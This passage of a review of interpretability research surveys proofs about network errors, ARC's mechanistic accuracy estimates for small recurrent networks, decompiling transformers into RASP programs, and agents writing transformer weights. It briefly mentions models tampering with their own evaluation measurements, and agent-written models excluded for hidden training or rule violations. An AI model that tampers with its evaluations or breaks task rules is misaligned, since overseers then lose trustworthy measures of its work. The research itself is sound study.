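The most serious obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The QK table is a product of four matrices, and they could approximate that product by a single component with a small error. To save more work, they then tried approximating each of the four matrices first. Each of those errors was also small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial.

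The gap arises because real errors mostly cancel. If 64 errors of size 0.1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.8. A proof that establishes nothing about the signs has to allow for a sum of 6.4, and the next matrix then multiplies that larger figure. Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors in a trained network often cancel for no short reason other than that they look random. Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with the modular addition networks, where their guaranteed limits were far above the actual errors.

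One way around this problem is to replace the proof with an estimate, which gives up certainty and treats unexplained errors as random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on max-of-K, has taken this approach.

### Estimates without samples

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, trained on simple tasks. The collection includes transformers, but the three models ARC analyzes are all recurrent networks, which read one number at a time. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

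ARC equates explaining a trained network with producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one derived from the network's structure without running the network on examples. For a network that picks one of ten options, "10% accuracy" is a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one. ARC judges these estimates by two measures.

The first compares the estimate with random sampling. If a network's accuracy is $p$, testing it on $n$ random inputs gives an estimate with an average squared error of

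$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

A mechanistic estimate should have an error no larger than this for the same compute. Any single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC adds noise to the network's weights and averages the squared error over many noisy versions.

The second measure, surprise accounting, counts surprise in bits. A check that had one chance in $2^k$ of coming out as it did adds $k$ bits. The total includes every check in the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding when this total is no greater than the bits of selection that training applied to the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is 10 bits of selection. This rules out explanations that just list what the network does case by case, since each case adds bits.

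### The 10-parameter model

The smallest worked example reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons, which start at zero and change at each step according to

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\big)$$

A third matrix turns the final state into one score for each position. The mechanism is easiest to see in a cleaned-up version that ARC built by hand. If $u$ and $v$ are the values of its two neurons and $x$ is the next input, both neurons change at once:

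$$u \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x-u+v)\qquad v \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(u-v-x)$$

At the end, the first position gets the score $u-v$ and the second gets $v-u$.

After the first number, one neuron holds $x_0$ if it is positive and the other holds $-x_0$ if it is negative. The second step turns these into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The scores for the two positions are $x_1-x_0$ and $x_0-x_1$, so the position of the smaller number always scores higher. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0, then 2 and 0, and the scores are 2 and −2.

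The trained model has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less exact, and it errs about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC derived this rate from the weights. Because the network has no biases, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge the difference between the two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ for some positive $a_0$ and $a_1$. In four wedges, one coefficient is larger than the other in the direction that guarantees a correct answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal and differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore slightly tilted away from the line $x_0 = x_1$. The inputs are normally distributed and have no preferred direction, so the error rate is the share of a full turn that lies between the two lines:

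$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision. The surprise comes to about 40 bits. The signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them account for 14 bits, the comparison of coefficients in four wedges for 4, and their near equality in the other two wedges for 22. ARC considers it plausible that training selected the model this strongly, since training probably had to tune those two wedges, and is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding. But ARC did not measure the amount of selection, so its comparison of surprise with selection rests partly on judgement.

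### The 32-parameter and 432-parameter models

Checking the wedges one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next model has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the model's 32 parameters to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates roughly match sampling at the same compute. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the model, though it is less sure than before.

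The third model has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and has 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3%. Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. If $N_2$ and $N_4$ are their values and $x$ is the next input, their weights are close to

$$N_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(N_2+N_4)\qquad N_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x-N_2-N_4)$$

The sum $N_2+N_4$ is the running maximum (or 0, if no input has been positive), and $N_4$ is the amount by which the latest number raised it. On the sequence 2, 5, 3, the pair $(N_2, N_4)$ goes from (0, 2) to (2, 3) to (5, 0). Neuron 7 uses these two neurons to compute the gap between the running maximum and the latest number, and neurons 1 and 6 use them to do the same for a maximum that leaves out one recent number. ARC extended this idea into a hand-built model with 22 hidden neurons, which computes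 all ten maxima that leave out one number and is right 99% of the time.

Most of the trained model's other 11 neurons connect densely to one another, and ARC has not matched them to parts of the hand-built model. The formulas for the first five are also only approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the trained model's accuracy, and has made finding one an open challenge. It would consider a method that matches sampling a major research breakthrough.

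Soon after the announcement, one reader approximated the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, but the reader had not yet looked at ten of the other neurons. Keane found that the network becomes 100% accurate when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. He also reported that ablating almost any neuron greatly harms performance, and that the network seems to encode the answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest.

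Another participant asked for an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs. A reply described progress towards one. Once the two largest numbers have arrived, the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable sequence. If that sequence is known, each ReLU can be replaced by a fixed mask and the remaining steps multiplied into a single matrix. But this analysis takes the sequences as given and concentrates on the two largest numbers, while the errors come from the other numbers. Neither reader has posted an estimate of the accuracy, so there is nothing yet to compare with sampling on ARC's measures.

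### Is this more than understanding requires?

ARC's standard arguably has little to do with what people usually mean by understanding. Someone who can explain what five neurons compute, and can build a better network on the same principle, has learned a good deal about the 432-parameter model even if they can't derive its 95.3% accuracy. ARC agrees that it has some understanding of the model. But explaining how the network succeeds isn't enough to determine how often it fails. If we inferred from the idea behind the hand-built model that the network is always right, our estimate of its accuracy would be off by 4.7 percentage points, about the error we would expect from testing it on 20 random inputs.

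How much the leftover errors matter depends on the purpose. ARC wants to estimate the probability of events too rare to show up in samples, and for that the leftover errors are the whole problem. It also thinks that anyone who hopes to understand large language models completely should first be able to understand a model with a few hundred parameters completely. It admits, though, that its approach may not count as "interpretability", because an algorithm could produce a good estimate that no person can follow. Gross and colleagues defend their proofs on similar grounds, arguing that a proof breaks down where the understanding of the network is incomplete.

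A more radical objection is that faithful explanations aren't worth pursuing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, later wrote that the group abandoned interpretability research partly because of the low scores the method produced. He doubts that anyone will find very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models, and would judge methods that look inside a network by whether they help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it. This is a reasonable test of usefulness, but someone who wants to recover the algorithm still needs a test of faithfulness, because a method can detect tampering without revealing how the network computes anything.

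## Extracting a program automatically (up to 2026)

In most of the work so far, a person studied the weights or activations, guessed an algorithm and tested the guess. Researchers have since tried to automate more of this process and turn a trained network directly into readable code. Many of them express that code in RASP, the language the histogram task comes from.

### Programs with the shape of a transformer

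Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program processes all positions of a sequence at once. Its `select` operation marks every pair of positions that meets a condition, giving a grid like an attention pattern. For each row of the grid, `aggregate` averages a value over the marked positions. The remaining operations work on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

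In simplified notation, a program for the histogram task needs three lines:

```
1. same  = select(the other token is equal to mine, or is BOS)
2. share = aggregate(same, value: 1 at BOS, 0 elsewhere)
3. count = 1/share - 1
```

For example, take the input [A, B, D, D, B, B] with BOS in front. For each B, line 1 marks the BOS token and the three Bs. Line 2 averages one 1 and three 0s to get ¼, and line 3 turns ¼ into 3. For each D, the average is ⅓ and the count is 2. The program describes relation-based counting without referring to embeddings, overlaps or hidden neurons.

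In 2023, Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Because a compiled network's algorithm is known, researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds it. Compiled networks also provide training data for automatic methods. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* generates random RASP programs and compiles them to produce as many pairs of programs and weights as needed.

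Compiled weights are much easier to read than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so `share` would have its own coordinate, and each attention head carries out one step of the program. Training doesn't enforce this structure, so a trained network can store several variables in overlapping directions, spread one step over several heads and keep components that do nothing. A method that recovers programs from compiled networks may therefore fail on trained ones.

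### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from small transformers that they trained in the ordinary way. Their dialect of RASP, D-RASP, uses softmax in its `aggregate` operation so that a program can reproduce a transformer's attention exactly.

Every D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other token, and `pos` encodes the position in the same way. A `select` line compares two variables using a table of scores, and `project` uses a table to turn a variable into logits.

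The translation continues the path expansion of 2021. As before, a first-layer head's attention score splits into four tables, one for each pairing of token and position. A transformer with one layer and one head therefore becomes a program of 13 lines:

- four `select` lines for the four tables
- two `aggregate` lines, which collect tokens and positions from the places the head attends to
- one `element_wise_op` line for the feed-forward layer
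- five `project` lines, for `token`, `pos`, the two collected variables and the feed-forward output
- one line that adds up the logits

All the tables are products of the network's own matrices, so the program gives the same outputs as the network. The size of the embeddings no longer matters, because the rows and columns of the tables correspond to tokens and positions.

The division in layer normalisation is an obstacle here too. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed factor $\gamma'$:

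$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

They fit $\gamma'$ to change the network's outputs as little as possible. To support the assumption, they cite 2025 work in which language models lost little performance after fine-tuning without the division. But fine-tuning lets the other weights adjust, which decompilation doesn't do. If a particular network relies on the division, the method fails.

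The exact program also grows quickly with each added layer. Each head creates a new version of every variable that reaches it, so four heads multiply the number of variables by five. Treating the feed-forward layer's inputs separately then doubles that number. After four layers there are 20,000 variables, and each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it can read. With four heads per layer, the program has 56 lines for one layer and 16,201,616 for four.

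### Pruning the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove lines and check whether the output changes. They use Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which replaces a removed part with the constant that does the least damage. Each connection has a gate that training can open or close, and training minimises

$$D_{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections})$$

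The first term measures how far the pruned network's predictions differ from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter but less accurate program, so they try many values and compare the results.

Writing out 16 million lines before pruning would be impractical, so they prune in stages. They first prune whole connections, such as everything one head passes to another. Then they split the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those. Finally, they prune the individual pairs of variables that make up each attention score.

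The last stage can use zero as the replacement. If the key is a constant, the pair adds the same amount to every score in a row, which softmax cancels. If the query is a constant, some keys may still get more attention than others, so the method can replace the pair with a `select` line that reads only the key.

They also try to replace each feed-forward layer that reads several variables with a sum of smaller networks that read one variable each. This works often enough that 88% of the feed-forward operations in the published programs have a single input. But the smaller networks are newly trained, so the program now contains parts that were not in the original model.

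For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program to three lines.

### Naming what remains

The remaining lines still contain tables and functions full of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace these with entries from a library of simple operations they call primitives. For tables, the library includes "attend to the same token", "attend to the previous position" and "attend to BOS". For feed-forward functions, it includes passing the input through unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. If no primitive fits a table, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read. If none fits a function, they show which inputs lead to which outputs.

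Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` tables, 30% of the `project` tables and 19% of the feed-forward functions. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps, so the method automates finding the program's structure more than interpreting the program.

A decompilation counts as successful if its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which program and network agree at every scored position, is at least 90%. This is fairly strict for long outputs. With 100 positions and independent errors, the program would have to agree with the network about 99.9% of the time at each position. But the threshold applies before primitives are substituted. Substitution did not lower match accuracy on average, but in two of the published programs match accuracy fell below the threshold, from 92% to 80% and from 94% to 86%.

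### A program for nested brackets

One extracted program handles correctly nested brackets of a single type, up to four deep. The letter a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. At each position, the network has to output every token that may come next, including an end marker. This is the complete program that Huang and colleagues extracted, in simplified notation:

```
1. shares = aggregate(all positions so far, value: token)
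2. scores = feed_forward(shares)
3. logits = scores
4. valid  = sigmoid(logits)
```

Pruning has removed every `select` line, so in line 1 each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The variable `shares` therefore holds the fractions of BOS, a and b among the tokens so far.

Line 2 is the trained feed-forward function, which no primitive could replace. Huang and colleagues inferred from its outputs on sample inputs that it allows an a if the number of a's minus the number of b's is less than four, a b if there are more a's than b's, and the end marker if the numbers are equal.

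Line 3 passes these scores on unchanged, and line 4 turns each score into a separate yes or no because more than one token can be valid.

| Sequence after BOS | Share of BOS | Share of a | Share of b | Valid next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| a a b | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | a, b |
| a a a a | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | b |
| a b | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | a, end |

The function receives shares rather than counts, but because BOS always occurs exactly once, the function can test the depth by comparing the difference between the shares of a and b with four times the share of BOS. After pruning, the program matched the network on essentially all the test inputs.

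Wen and colleagues proved in 2023 that uniform attention is enough for nested brackets. Ordinary training produced it here, though not in every network. The network for a maximum depth of two gave different weights to a and b, and its program has nine lines even though its task is simpler. That network was also perfectly accurate on sequences of up to 150 tokens. So the length of an extracted program depends on the particular network as well as the task.

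### Programs for sorting and copying

The sorting program has five lines. Its `select` table gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. If the input is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the network has just written 4, it attends mostly to 9. The feed-forward function then keeps the largest entry of the resulting mixture. After 15 there is no larger number, so attention spreads out, and the function outputs the end marker for such a mixture.

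On the task of copying a string with no repeated tokens, the method found an induction head without anyone looking for one. The program's two `select` lines correspond to the previous-token head and the induction head described in 2021.

A harder task allows repeated tokens but no repeated pairs of neighbours, so the network has to match two tokens to find its place in the sequence. Early in training, one network did this by adding the scores from two separate matches. By the end, its feed-forward layer instead combined three neighbouring tokens into one large variable, and attention matched on that. The network copied almost perfectly at both points.

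### Which networks yielded a program

Huang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. They expected to find programs only in networks that also work on the longer sequences, because of a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs.

At first sight the results fit well. Networks generalised on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and all eight yielded programs. The three tasks on which no network generalised (binary addition, copying with repeats, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even) yielded none. The experiments also covered 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Networks generalised on 14 of these, and nine of those yielded programs. The three languages on which no network generalised yielded none.

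For each task, they had kept the network that generalised best out of many settings, so these figures don't describe typical networks. They also trained ten networks per task that differed only in their random starting points:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| More 0s or more 1s | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| The same for three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |
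| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Counting up from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The link between generalising and yielding a program is weaker here. At least three networks yielded programs but did not generalise well, and no program came from at least three that did. The table also shows that different random starting points can lead to different programs, though Huang and colleagues describe these programs as similar.

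### What a failed extraction means

Huang and colleagues think the method fails on networks that don't generalise because those networks probably use tangled shortcuts for which no short program exists. The failures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

An alternative explanation is that the test is too strict for these networks. A program has to match a network on sequences of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which the network fails and may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but failed on longer sequences. When they required a match only on the training lengths, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, removing the division in layer normalisation still reduced the match to almost nothing.

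Layer normalisation also explains why no program was extracted for five formal languages on which networks generalised perfectly. One of these languages consists of the string "abab" repeated any number of times. The next letter depends only on the position within the pattern, so the behaviour has a short description. The failure shows that this network relies on the division in layer normalisation, but it doesn't show that the network's algorithm is complicated.

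The conjecture itself is also in doubt. In *Beyond Memorization*, Cheng (2025) generated hundreds of tasks from short programs in a related dialect, and the results did not support the conjecture. Cheng tested whether a short program predicts generalisation, while Huang and colleagues looked for programs inside networks that already generalise, so both results can be right. But if the conjecture is unreliable, a network's failure to generalise is weaker evidence that it contains no program. In its course notes, *RASP*, Bau Lab adds that the conjecture's measure of simplicity is underdeveloped and that the conjecture ignores how training proceeds.

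A successful extraction can also leave a lot unexplained. For strings with an even number of a's, the program finds the position of BOS, and a single feed-forward function uses that position and the current one to determine whether the string may end. The program shows where the computation happens, but not how the function tells odd distances from even ones. Finding that out would require going back to weights and sweeps.

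### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can restrict a network during training so that it converts easily into a program, instead of extracting a program from an ordinary network. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). In their networks, each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so variables don't overlap. Each part of the network learns which variables to use as inputs, and each variable takes a limited number of values. After training, a fixed procedure translates the network into code.

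*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to ordinary numbers. The residual stream of its Discrete Transformer is a list of single numbers. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small feed-forward unit usually reads just two numbers. Each choice between inputs starts as a weighted mixture, so that gradient descent can adjust it. A temperature that falls from 10 to 0.1 during training forces each choice towards a single option.

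The restrictions allow attention to be interpreted with two statistical tests. One checks whether a head nearly always attends a fixed number of positions back, and the other checks whether it attends to the largest or smallest number within a window. Heads that fit neither pattern were redundant or too weak to matter. For the feed-forward units, Zhang and colleagues use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a unit's recorded inputs and outputs. They then substitute backwards from the final output until only the input is left.

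In one task, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of the last two is 1. If $x$ is the current input and $y$ the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

$$z = 3.57\,(y-0.41)(x-0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,z + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,y$$

Multiplying this out gives approximately

$$0.99\,x + 0.99\,y - 2.00\,xy + 0.01$$

Rounding the coefficients gives $x + y - 2xy$, which is 0 when the two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. The original numbers look arbitrary because the unit and the output layer each do part of the computation, which is simple only when the two parts are combined.

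The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on division by three and 2% on a simulation of magnetic motion. MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, solved 21 of the same 24 tasks. The Discrete Transformer's programs also fitted five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the success rate applies only to problems suited to the method.

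The main drawback is the limit on what the network can compute. Each head copies one number and each unit combines a few, so a task that needs information from the whole sequence may require more layers as the sequence grows. An ordinary attention head can average a whole sequence in one step, as in the bracket program. Networks with more heads and units than the task requires also produce longer programs with many duplicate steps.

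Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a looser restriction in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and then pruned each model to the part needed for one simple task. Those parts were often small enough for a person to follow. But at a fixed model size, making the weights sparser reduced capability, and it remained difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

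### A different network from the ordinary one

Critics usually object that these designs explain a network nobody would otherwise have trained. The restrictions can change which algorithm the network learns, as well as how that algorithm is expressed. For example, fixing the attention weights led networks trained on modular addition to use the pizza algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues show the effect deliberately. To find the larger of two numbers, their network normally computes a formula with a ReLU. When they removed the feed-forward units, it learned an attention head that picks out the larger number instead. In another task, each output $y_t$ depends on the current input $x_t$ and the two previous outputs:

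$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

When they hid those two outputs, the network found an equivalent rule:

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

We can derive this by substituting the first rule's expression for $y_{t-1}$. Zhang and colleagues present this control as an advantage, and it is one for a scientist who wants a formula that describes some data. It is less useful for someone who wants to know how an ordinary transformer does the task, because the readable network may do it differently.

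Gao and colleagues report preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones, which would partly answer the objection. Decompilation largely avoids the objection because Huang and colleagues start from a network trained by standard methods and test the program against it. The method has so far worked only on small networks that each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be turned into a short program, but think it plausible that one contains such programs for particular tasks.

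### Agents that write weights and explain them

Language-model agents can also produce transformers with a known algorithm. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had agents write the weights of small transformers in code, without training. This is the reverse of recovering an algorithm, but their method of checking explanations is relevant to both tasks.

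The agents worked on 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor. After each attempt, an agent saw its accuracy on 200 examples and revised the weights. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples per task. The smallest perfect models had a median of 166 parameters, compared with 41,600 for those written by the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

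Most of the solutions are textbook algorithms in the form of weights. For the greatest common divisor, the network repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers $(A, B)$ with

$$\big(|A-B|,\ \min(A,B)\big)$$

Any number that divides both $A$ and $B$ also divides their difference, so the greatest common divisor stays the same until one number reaches zero. The network does each step with three ReLU units and repeats it 1,000 times.

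To test whether these models are understandable, Mehta and colleagues had an agent describe each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session then had to rebuild the model from only the task and the description. All the rebuilt models for algorithmic tasks were 100% accurate, but this alone means little, since agents can solve these tasks without a description. However, the rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while models built without the description had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions therefore conveyed something about the particular solution, although two networks of similar size can still work differently.

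The agents also wrote models for four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. These models make mistakes, which allows a better test, because an explanation that reproduces the mistakes has captured more than the task. The rebuilt models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for models built without the description.

Mehta and colleagues also had another agent check for hidden training and other rule violations, and they excluded the few models that failed. They confirmed that changing the task data did not change the weights the code produced. But Opus 5.5 wrote the best models, described them, rebuilt them and judged them, so the descriptions may be clearer to another copy of Opus 5.5 than to a person.

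Researchers could apply the same rebuilding test to an agent's explanation of a trained network. But the agent's job would be much harder, because it would have to find the algorithm in weights that nobody wrote to be readable.
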